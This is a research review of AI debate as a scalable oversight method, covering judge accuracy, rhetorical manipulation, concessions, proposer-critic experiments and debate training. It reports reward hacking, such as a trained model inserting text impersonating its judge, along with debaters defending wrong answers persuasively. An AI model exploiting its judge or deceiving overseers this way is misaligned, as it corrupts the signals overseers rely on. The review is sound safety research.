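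The developer then runs assigned debates on the same questions. On all 100, one copy argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so the judge can't tell the 90 questions on which the copies would otherwise agree from the 10 on which they would disagree, and she has to decide from the arguments alone. If she picks the right side 80% of the time, she scores 80, even though the debaters know as much as they did before.

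Assigned debate does help the judge on the five questions where both copies are wrong. Their agreement would mislead her every time, but in an assigned debate one of them has to argue for the right answer. If she is right 80% of the time on these questions too, she gets four of the five.

Unlike proposer-critic debate, open debate forces one debater to oppose the other. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* defended adversarial designs, arguing that supervisors need to know how a judge copes with an opponent who is really trying to win.

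Letting models choose their answers doesn't guarantee a better result. In a forum post on coding and reasoning tasks, Elasky and Nakasako report that judges did worse with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. Debate also made it harder for judges to notice when both debaters were wrong.

A model's choice of side doesn't always show what it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded four models' views on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. They then described to each model a judge who leaned against its view and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to pick the judge's side. If two debaters agree for that reason, their agreement only reflects the view the judge already held.

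Hiding the debaters' agreement can explain why a judge is less accurate than the debaters, but not why she does worse than she would alone, since a judge answering alone doesn't know what they believe either. To do worse, she has to be misled by the debate itself. For example, she may see a debater argue confidently for the wrong answer and conclude that an easy question is hard. Researchers could test this by telling only some judges that the experimenters assigned the sides.

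### Rhetoric in detective stories

The way a debater presents a case can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each made three speeches, and neither could invent facts. The judges had not read the stories.

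The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four manipulations. They placed information to anchor the judge's later thinking, added logical fallacies, added technical or legal jargon, or made the speeches longer. They applied each manipulation to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. For each story, they made two versions of every manipulation on each side and kept one ordinary debate, which gave 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

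The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when the first speaker used the manipulation, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. The shift is half of that gap. The manipulation therefore raised accuracy when the side using it was right and lowered accuracy when that side was wrong.

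No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but only about 75 people saw each manipulation. Length came closest to significance (p = 0.052), but it may not test style alone, because the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason.

The effect is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary debate, because Liu and colleagues first tested each manipulated debate on six model judges. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already worked on at least one model. This selection is still fairly realistic, since a developer who trains debaters to win would also favour whatever works on the judge.

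The other, more serious feature is that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged. The opponent was still answering the original version, so it never pointed out the fallacies or questioned the jargon. This isolates the effect of the rewriting, but it removes the main protection that debate is supposed to offer. The experiment therefore doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side has a chance to respond.

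It also can't show whether debate helped or harmed these judges, because nobody judged the cases by reading the stories alone. The judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The design was balanced, so their overall accuracy must have been about 52%, barely better than chance.

Those two figures mean that judges sided with the first speaker in 63% of debates where that speaker was right and 59% where that speaker was wrong, so speaking first seems to have mattered more than being right. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the difference in accuracy could partly reflect two of the stories being harder. In experiments with model judges, Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that the judge favoured the second speaker when that debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying,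 while Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between taking turns and writing at the same time.

The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising rhetoric may have protected them, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to call an argument biased once they have rejected it. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive.

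### Arguments without evidence

Khan and colleagues tested the role of evidence by changing what debaters could show the judge, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. In the standard version, debaters could both quote the story and argue. In the other two, they could only quote or only argue. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone.

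A debater with the wrong answer can easily win over the judge when it can only argue, because it can make up a version of the story that fits its answer. When it can also quote the story, it can use its arguments to explain away passages that count against its answer, which is probably why the judge did worse with both arguments and quotations than with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, because people find debates with them more natural to read.

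Verifying quotations doesn't fully protect the judge. Model judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite their instructions. Kenton and colleagues doubt that supervisors of very capable AI will have anything as reliable as this quotation check. A debater can't show why a proof fails by quoting a story, so the judge has to follow the argument itself.

When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, the accuracy of weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. The researchers suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on.

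To choose between draft arguments, Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo estimate how likely each draft was to win. But its estimates fell from round to round for the wrong side and rose for the right side, so the wrong side probably doesn't become more convincing to every judge. A simpler explanation is that weak judges lose track of long exchanges, which would also fit their remark that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not deliberate well as the rounds continued.

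### The judge's own reasoning

Asking judges to think before giving a verdict did not help them in the 2024 experiments and sometimes made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning pays less attention to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own.

They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, judges who reason first should give verdicts closer to the answers they would give without a debate, which researchers could check by comparing the two on each question. The judges might instead have made mistakes in their written reasoning and then stuck to them.

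Khan and colleagues got a related result by training GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the New York debates between people. Training it to give only the right answer made it a better judge, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it a worse one. They think the imitation interfered with learning to weigh arguments. Both results come from models built before it was common to train models to reason at length, so current judges may well benefit from thinking first.

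A judge can also overlook a good objection, as Gemini 1.5 Pro often did in the PrOntoQA debates that Kenton and colleagues read. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, some judges summarised what a critic said instead of checking it.

The debater with the wrong answer seems to have been more active on TruthfulQA, where Kenton and colleagues read another 12 mistakes by Gemini 1.5 Pro. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and this debater interpreted it in a way that supported its answer. In two more, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. Two mistakes came from poor arguments by the honest debater and one from the judge's logic. The last question could not be settled without outside information. The six ambiguous questions are evidence about the dataset as much as about debate, since the "wrong" answer might have been defensible under a different reading.

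### When the honest debater argues badly

In debates about stories, the debater assigned the wrong answer often won because the honest debater missed its best evidence. Khan and colleagues reviewed every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer (12% of debates, or about 60 verdicts), comparing the transcript and the judge's explanation with the story. A wrong verdict could have several causes.

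| Cause of a wrong verdict after a debate | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Honest debater chose poor quotations | 67% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 26% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| Right answer was only implied by the story | 14% |
| Debate was confusing even for an attentive judge | 9% |
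| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 5% |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2% |

Honest debaters often left out a passage from the story that clearly supported the right answer or refuted a claim by the other side. They also repeated quotations. Selecting the best of 16 drafts could not fully solve this, because the model that chose between the drafts was not given the story and could not detect that a better passage existed.

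Unlike explanations that blame a clever liar or a gullible judge, this one suggests that a debater that is better at finding evidence should win more of these debates, even with the same judge. It would also explain why GPT-4-Turbo debaters, which mostly used verified quotations, produced better results than weaker models that more often quoted text that wasn't in the story.

However, 67% probably overstates how much poor evidence mattered. The researchers knew the right answer and could search the story for a better passage, and after a defeat it is easy to find something the loser should have said. They don't report how often honest debaters chose poor quotations in debates they won. If that figure were also close to 67%, poor quotations would explain little about why honest debaters lost.

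The explanation also fits stories better than problems the judge can see in full. On PrOntoQA, where the judge's logic was the main problem, Kenton and colleagues blamed the honest debater for only one mistake. Those debates had a model judge, while Khan and colleagues studied human judges, so either the task or the judge could account for the difference. Still, it makes sense that finding evidence matters most when the judge can't look for it herself, and following the logic matters most when she already has all the evidence.

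### Debaters who concede

All of these experiments used debaters that developers had trained to be honest. When such a model has to defend a wrong answer, it sometimes gives up, especially on datasets such as MMLU, where wrong answers are hard to defend convincingly. Khan and colleagues found that some debaters pointed out the errors they had introduced into their own solutions to reach the assigned answer.

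They tried to prevent concessions by changing the prompt, but could not eliminate them on those datasets. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. The problem was smaller on QuALITY because a long story usually contains passages that make the most tempting wrong answer look plausible.

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues made each debater argue consistently from a general view of the topic, because they worried that debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position while appearing to disagree.

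Concessions make debate look safer than it would be with a debater that is willing to lie. If the wrong side concedes a share *c* of the debates, and the judge is right in a share *a* of the others, then:

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

Suppose the debater assigned the wrong answer concedes in 20% of debates, and the judge is right in 70% of the rest. If each concession counts as a correct judgment, her measured accuracy is 20% + 80% × 70%, or 76%. If she scores 75% alone, debate seems to raise her accuracy by one point. But if that debater never conceded and she was right in 70% of all debates, debate would lower her accuracy by five points. The drop would probably be smaller, because models are likely to concede when the wrong answer is hardest to defend, and a debater that never conceded would struggle with those questions too.

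A model that doesn't concede may still argue less convincingly for something it doesn't believe. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models won more often when they defended their own views. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the arguments against the model's own views as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. The models may have won more often because the judge in the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already shared many of their views, rather than because they argued better.

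It's also unclear how much a model more willing to lie would gain against a capable opponent. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive drafts for both debaters, the side with the right answer benefited more, and the judge's accuracy rose. When they did the same for a lone consultant, the wrong answers benefited more and accuracy fell. They suggest that honesty training had left the consultant bad at defending wrong answers, so it had more room to improve there. In the debates, an opponent could attack the improved arguments. But all the debaters were models trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments with "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to be honest.

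## When does a critic help a judge who can see the whole problem?

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that proposer-critic debate, in which the critic may agree with the solution, helped three of five judges on problems the judges could read in full. The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model.

They used 976 competition programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

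The judge reads the problem, the solution, the critic's stance and reasons, and two rounds of speeches, then gives a verdict on the solution. In the main baseline, open consultancy, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

### Solving a problem and grading an answer

A judge can work alone on these tasks by solving the problem itself or by grading the proposer's solution without reading any arguments. These two baselines give very different results.

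| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Judge grades correctly, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 75.8% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 74.9% |

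Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but graded three quarters of the solutions correctly. Random guessing would get half of all verdicts right but would almost never produce a whole correct grid. After debates, Gemini 3 Flash graded 91.7% of solutions correctly. Of the 79-point gap between this and the 12.5% of puzzles it solved, 63 points come from having an answer to grade, so the fair baseline for debate is grading alone.

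### Scoring a judge that tends to approve

When most solutions are correct, a judge can be right most of the time by approving everything. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, that judge is 60% accurate. A judge that approves 36 of the 60 correct solutions and rejects 24 of the 40 wrong ones is also 60% accurate, but its verdicts give some information about which solutions are correct.

Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, which averages one score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions:

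F1 for right solutions = 2 × right solutions approved / (2 × right solutions approved + all mistakes)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × wrong solutions rejected / (2 × wrong solutions rejected + all mistakes)

The judge that approves everything has an F1 score of 0.75 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.375. The other judge's macro-F1 is 0.59. Scores below are multiplied by 100.

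A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts even when they are just as informative. If half the solutions are right, a judge that approves half of them at random scores 50, while one that approves 90% at random scores about 40.

The objection is sound in principle but doesn't change the result. In reply, the experimenters reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions approved and the share of wrong solutions rejected. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on this measure, however often it approves. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for the Gemini pair, 13.1 for Opus and 14.3 for the larger Qwen pair. The difference was only 1.1 points for gpt-oss and −0.7 for the smaller Qwen pair. The three pairs with large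 gains also gained 8 to 11 points in plain accuracy.

### What debate added

The macro-F1 scores for all five pairs are below. Small mismatches in the gains come from rounding.

| Debater and judge | Grading alone | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain over consultancy | Debate's gain over grading alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | +14.0 | +18.7 |
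| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | +15.7 | +15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 | +17.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

The three large gains over consultancy are statistically significant. The estimates for Gemini and Opus are rough because they rest on only about 120 puzzles, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus. The two small effects are measured more precisely, and a true gain of more than four points would be surprising for either pair.

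Debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. Opus 4.5 approved 70% of the wrong grids after consultancy and 47% after debate. Elasky and colleagues stress this because a developer who used the verdicts as rewards would reward bad work whenever the judge approved a wrong solution.

For Opus, though, how debate helped depends on the baseline. When Opus graded alone, it approved only 40% of the wrong grids, fewer than after debate, but it also rejected 35% of the right ones. Debate reduced those rejections to about 1%. So compared with grading alone, debate helped Opus by leading it to approve more grids, though a few more of those were wrong. The other two judges that gained from debate approved fewer wrong solutions after it than under either baseline.

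### A critic that grades better than the judge

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, but this does not by itself explain why a critic helps. All five debaters graded solutions more accurately than they solved problems, yet only three of the critics helped. The comparison again mixes solving with grading. A critic that approved everything its own model wrote would grade exactly as accurately as the model solves problems, so even a slight ability to spot mistakes makes its grading more accurate than its solving.

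Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps if it grades better than the judge does alone and the judge checks what it says. The critics' scores below follow from their published error rates. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Judge grading alone | Critic | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
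|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 89.8 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 74.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 85.6 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 73.1 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 73.5 | 67% | 53% |

The condition on grading fits the results well. The three critics that helped were 12 to 20 points better than their judges, while the smaller Qwen critic was less than a point better and the gpt-oss critic was nearly six points worse. But with only five pairs, the three that gained would also be the three with the largest critic advantage one time in ten, even if that advantage had nothing to do with the gain. The experimenters acknowledge that these three are also the most capable pairs, so some other ability could be responsible.

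### Does the judge have to check?

The evidence that checking matters is weaker. In the five pairs, judges with a much better critic kept checking, while judges without a better critic checked less. No judge had a much better critic and failed to check. That case would show whether checking matters, because a judge that simply copied a better critic would also improve.

After debate, the judges seem to have mostly copied their critics. The three judges that improved all scored within about three points of their critics. The updated version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of solutions it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The experimenters say the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", even though it had seemed to check 98% of its correct verdicts. Critics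 tend to be wrong on harder questions, so part of the drop would have happened even without copying. An experimenter could separate the effect of copying from that of difficulty by giving a judge the same solution twice, once with a critic that agrees with it and once with a critic that objects.

The fall from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss is also hard to interpret, because the judge's score didn't fall. If the judge had started copying its critic, its score would have dropped from 78 to about 73, but it scored 79. The judge may have checked without showing it, and the saved gpt-oss transcripts may lack some of the model's reasoning. The rates also come from Claude Opus, which read the transcripts and filled in a questionnaire, and no human checked its labels.

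If the judge mostly copies the critic's verdict, a developer could skip the judge and use that verdict directly. This would take less compute and be about as accurate in these experiments, but the developer would be trusting the strong model to supervise itself. These critics had no reason to deceive anyone, so the results can't show how a judge would respond to a critic that had a reason to deceive it.

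### Three transcripts

Elasky and colleagues illustrate their explanation with individual debates and print three of them in full. Two of these transcripts contradict the paper's summaries of them.

In one problem, a program must build a tree with *n* points, in which every point except the root hangs from another. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points at or below it, and these sizes must add up to a given number *s*. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No". The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the root. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Given 3 points and a total of 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree whose sizes add up to 5.

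When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, graded this program alone, it worked through the examples from the problem statement and one other easy case, then approved the program. After the debate, it worked through the case with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 and rejected the program. The summary describes this as a success for the critic, which supplies the lower bound for the judge to check.

But the critic had agreed with the proposer that the program had no bugs, and it ended by telling the judge that no counterexamples existed. While drafting its first speech, the critic worked out that the minimum was 2*n* − 1 and that the program would fail on 2 points with a total of 2. It noted that its instructions forbade it to change position, and kept defending the program. In its next speech, the proposer responded to a concern about this exact input, which the critic had raised only in its draft reasoning, so the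 other participants could probably read that reasoning. The judge may have got the idea from there, but it came up with the counterexample it used.

Much the same happened with a puzzle judged by Opus 4.5. The proposer's grid contained copies of the input in two corners. The critic considered objecting, decided it couldn't prove the point, and agreed with the proposer. The judge went back to the five example pairs, found that the input appeared only once in each output, and rejected the grid, which had 165 wrong cells. In both cases the critic's verdict was wrong, but its reasoning was useful, including an objection it had dropped.

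The third transcript is meant to show a judge ignoring a correct objection. The task is to compute how many grid points to block so that no path leads out of a circle of radius *n*. The proposer's program rounded *n* up to a power of two and multiplied the result by four. According to the summary, the program fails when *n* = 0, the critic points this out, and the judge invents a line of code that handles the case.

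That line is in the program, which correctly prints 1 when *n* = 0. The critic misread the code, claiming that the program multiplied *n* itself by four and so would fail at *n* = 0 and *n* = 3. The program gets both right, and the judge dismissed the claim after comparing it with the code.

The program still uses the wrong formula. At *n* = 4 it prints 16, but the right answer is 20. The critic missed this and endorsed the formula as correct. The judge then used the same formula to fill in the "expected output" column of its table, including 64 for *n* = 10, where the right answer is 56. The program's output therefore matched the table, and the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

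This debate therefore shows a different failure from the one in the summary. The judge did check the objection, but did so by testing the program against the program's own assumption. The debate also shows that a critic can earn credit for a right verdict without giving the judge any true information to use. Three hand-picked debates prove little about the averages, but they give little support to the claim that judges succeed by checking critics' correct objections and fail by ignoring them.

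### One critique is enough

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates without the two rounds of speeches, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's stance and reasons. For the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with or without the speeches in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores did not differ significantly. For the smaller Qwen pair, adding the speeches changed 104 rejections to approvals and 28 approvals to rejections but did not improve the score.

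A single critique also costs less than a full debate. With the Opus models, it cost about $0.76 per puzzle instead of $1.55, and with the Gemini models, it cost $0.13 instead of $0.49.

The rules may partly explain why the speeches didn't help. Debaters can't change position, so a critic that discovers its mistake, as in the tree problem, has to keep repeating its original position with more conviction. Both sides also write at the same time, so each reply comes a round late. Letting the critic withdraw might make the extra rounds more useful.

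Without the speeches, one model is just reviewing another's work. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 thought that even the full version looked more like a "scaffolded grader" than a debate, and the experimenters agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The result is good evidence that independent criticism helps, but it is little evidence about the contest between opponents that Irving and colleagues proposed.

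Running a second model does not alone explain the gain. When two consultants independently solved and defended the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge did not do significantly better than with one consultant (+2.1 points, p = 0.24), and the smaller Qwen judge did worse (−5.6 points, p = 0.003). There is no such test for the puzzles.

### How much depends on the judge's instructions

The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, trace the program for itself, reject a solution only if it could name an input on which the solution failed, and lean towards approval when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed these passages for the larger Qwen pair and also tried a judge as large as the debaters.

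| Judge and instructions | Grading alone | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | +1.9 (not significant) |

With the simpler instructions, debate's score hardly changes, while the baselines' scores rise towards it. For the smaller judge, debate's gain over consultancy falls from 14 points to 7.3, because the original instructions had lowered consultancy's score. The experimenters treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. Debate's gain over the judge grading alone is 10.1 points with the simpler instructions.

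They suspect that the sceptical passages made the judge reject correct programs, but this can't be the main reason. Under the original instructions, only 3.5% of the judge's verdicts in consultancy were wrongful rejections, so removing all of them would have raised its score to about 73, not 77. The demand for a failing input seems a more likely cause. A judge without a critic has to find that input itself, and is instructed to approve the program if it can't.

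Simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all formats, partly because more of its verdicts were in a form the software couldn't read. Elasky and colleagues did not try simpler instructions on the puzzles, so nobody knows how much of the 14.0 and 15.7 points would remain with them.

### Maths problems and faulty tests

In June 2026, the experimenters added olympiad maths problems for three of the pairs and counted two of those pairs as further successes because debate beat consultancy. The updated post also gives the scores for the judge grading alone, which are less encouraging.

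| Debater and judge | Grading alone | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Consultancy lowered all three scores by 7 to 11 points, mostly because the consultant persuaded judges to approve wrong answers. For gpt-oss, debate only restored the score it had when grading alone. The smaller Qwen judge scored five points lower after debates than when grading alone, and a single critique without speeches brought it back to 62.5. So even open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend instead of being assigned one at random, can be too easy a baseline for debate to beat.

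Maths is also an awkward test for a critic, because models in pilot debates often reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning. A critic that truthfully reports the faulty step and rejects the solution counts as wrong.

Unreliable answer keys may also have distorted earlier results. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that GPT-5-nano approved 90% of wrong programs after debates between two proposers, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% without any arguments. They later blamed the benchmark, BigCodeBench. A review found problems with 646 of its 1,140 tasks. In one, the instructions imply that 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test accepts only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge approved them, so all three were marked wrong. Such errors could explain much of the 90%, but Elasky and Nakasako do not report repeating that experiment on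 the repaired tasks.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring, on a small sample of any new kind of task, whether a critic grades better than the judge does alone before using it. This is sensible for code, where tests supply the right answers. For a research proposal or a long plan, someone would first have to establish which answers in the sample are right, and people want a critic because that is hard to do. In all five pairs, the critic and judge also come from the same model family, so the critic may miss the same mistakes as the judge, and labels from a related model could miss them too.

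## Do losses at test time count against debate as a training method?

Most of the judges so far heard models that had not been trained to debate. Irving and colleagues proposed a training method, in which models debate many times and each win makes the winning behaviour more likely. After training, the debate is optional, because the user only needs the answer that a debater states before the arguments begin. On this view, debate should be evaluated by the answers a model gives once it has learned what wins, so it matters little that a judge does worse after hearing two prompted models.

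The argument that training by debate will produce true answers concerns a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can win more often by changing only its own strategy. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, a liar facing a good opponent would win more often by telling the truth, so lying is not part of any equilibrium.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about ten splits the judge checks the one number left. If Bob can count primes, he always finds the error, so Alice does best to say 168. If he only guesses, he finds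 a single error about once in a thousand debates, and Alice's false claim wins the rest.

The guarantee therefore depends on skilled debaters. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only after training on the judge's verdicts has converged, and they treated their prompted debates as a proxy for debates after such training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer could argue that a model is safe, also relies mainly on theory about training rather than on test results. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether debate will work when the debaters have limited computing power.

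### What a fallible judge rewards

But the judge who gives the rewards also determines the equilibrium. If a confident tone misleads her, she will reward it, and debaters will learn to sound confident whether or not they are right. Bob's correct refutation wins only if she can follow it. A loss at test time is therefore a warning that some arguments for wrong answers already work on this judge, before anyone has trained a model to find more.

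Researchers who work on debate training accept much of this. In a post about their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. They hope debate can prevent it.

Debaters may also fail to reach the equilibrium. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier guarantees assume the debaters know how the judge decides, whereas a model in training has to learn this from verdicts. In one of their toy examples, the proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer and a flawed argument. If the critic keeps giving a reply that misses the flaw, the wrong answer wins every round and the proposer never tries another. The usual objective gives the critic no reason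 to change, because it scores each strategy by its worst case, and in the worst case every reply loses. If training instead penalises the critic only for losing rounds it could have won, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long training lasts.

A single error by the judge can also cause many mistakes by the learner. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, *k* wrong labels cause about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. For debate, where the learner sees only the judge's verdicts, Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*, where *d* is the number the learner would make with a perfect judge. These worst cases don't predict how often a language model would go wrong. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one model to make claims and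 another to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. Training led to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or to uninformative debates, but the models had only about a billion parameters.

### Persuasive debaters in 2024

Researchers first looked for indirect evidence by making prompted debaters more persuasive. In 2024, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models. Some chose the best of several drafts, and others revised their arguments after criticism. The researchers rated the debaters in a tournament using Elo, the chess scale on which a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions.

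The GPT-4-Turbo judge was right more often when debaters had higher persuasiveness ratings, but less often when consultants did. Measuring persuasiveness requires no answer key, so Khan and colleagues took the result as a sign that training models to win debates may make them more truthful.

However, a debater's underlying model predicted its rating better than extra drafts or revisions did. Part of the trend therefore shows that more capable debaters help the judge, not that pressure to persuade does. Accuracy also rose when the same model chose from more drafts, which is closer to what training would do.

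In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the effect was weaker on tasks where the judge couldn't see the source, and there was no clear trend on tasks where the judge could see everything. Choosing the best of four drafts made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues call a mildly negative sign for training. If judges who can see the problem mostly rely on their own knowledge, the reward mostly reflects their own opinion, and training by debate would differ little from training with the judge alone.

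*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained its debaters, which made judges more accurate. But the debaters were assigned their answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

### Training against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a more direct test at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

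The same model played the proposer, called Alice, and the critic, called Bob. The initials give the setups their names.

| Setup | What decides the proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| A | The judge reads the solution |
| AB | The judge reads the solution and a critique |
| ABA | The judge reads the solution, a critique and the proposer's rebuttal |
| Answer key | Software checks the final answer |

The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic therefore gets a higher reward for convincing the judge that a solution is wrong, even when it is correct. In the first three setups, the researchers use the correct answers only to measure progress.

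To track how reliable the judge is, they use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Plain accuracy can mislead here because the proposer gets better at maths during training, and a judge that approved everything would then seem to improve too. The formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

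Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 50 of them and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.58. If the proposer learns to sound more convincing, the judge might approve 58 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. The approval rate then rises from 60% to 88% and the MCC falls to 0.33, although the proposer solves no more problems. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking, where a model gets more reward by exploiting the judge's errors, as a fall in MCC during training.

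This happened when the model trained with the judge alone. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

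| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (A) | 72.6% |
| Debate (AB) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

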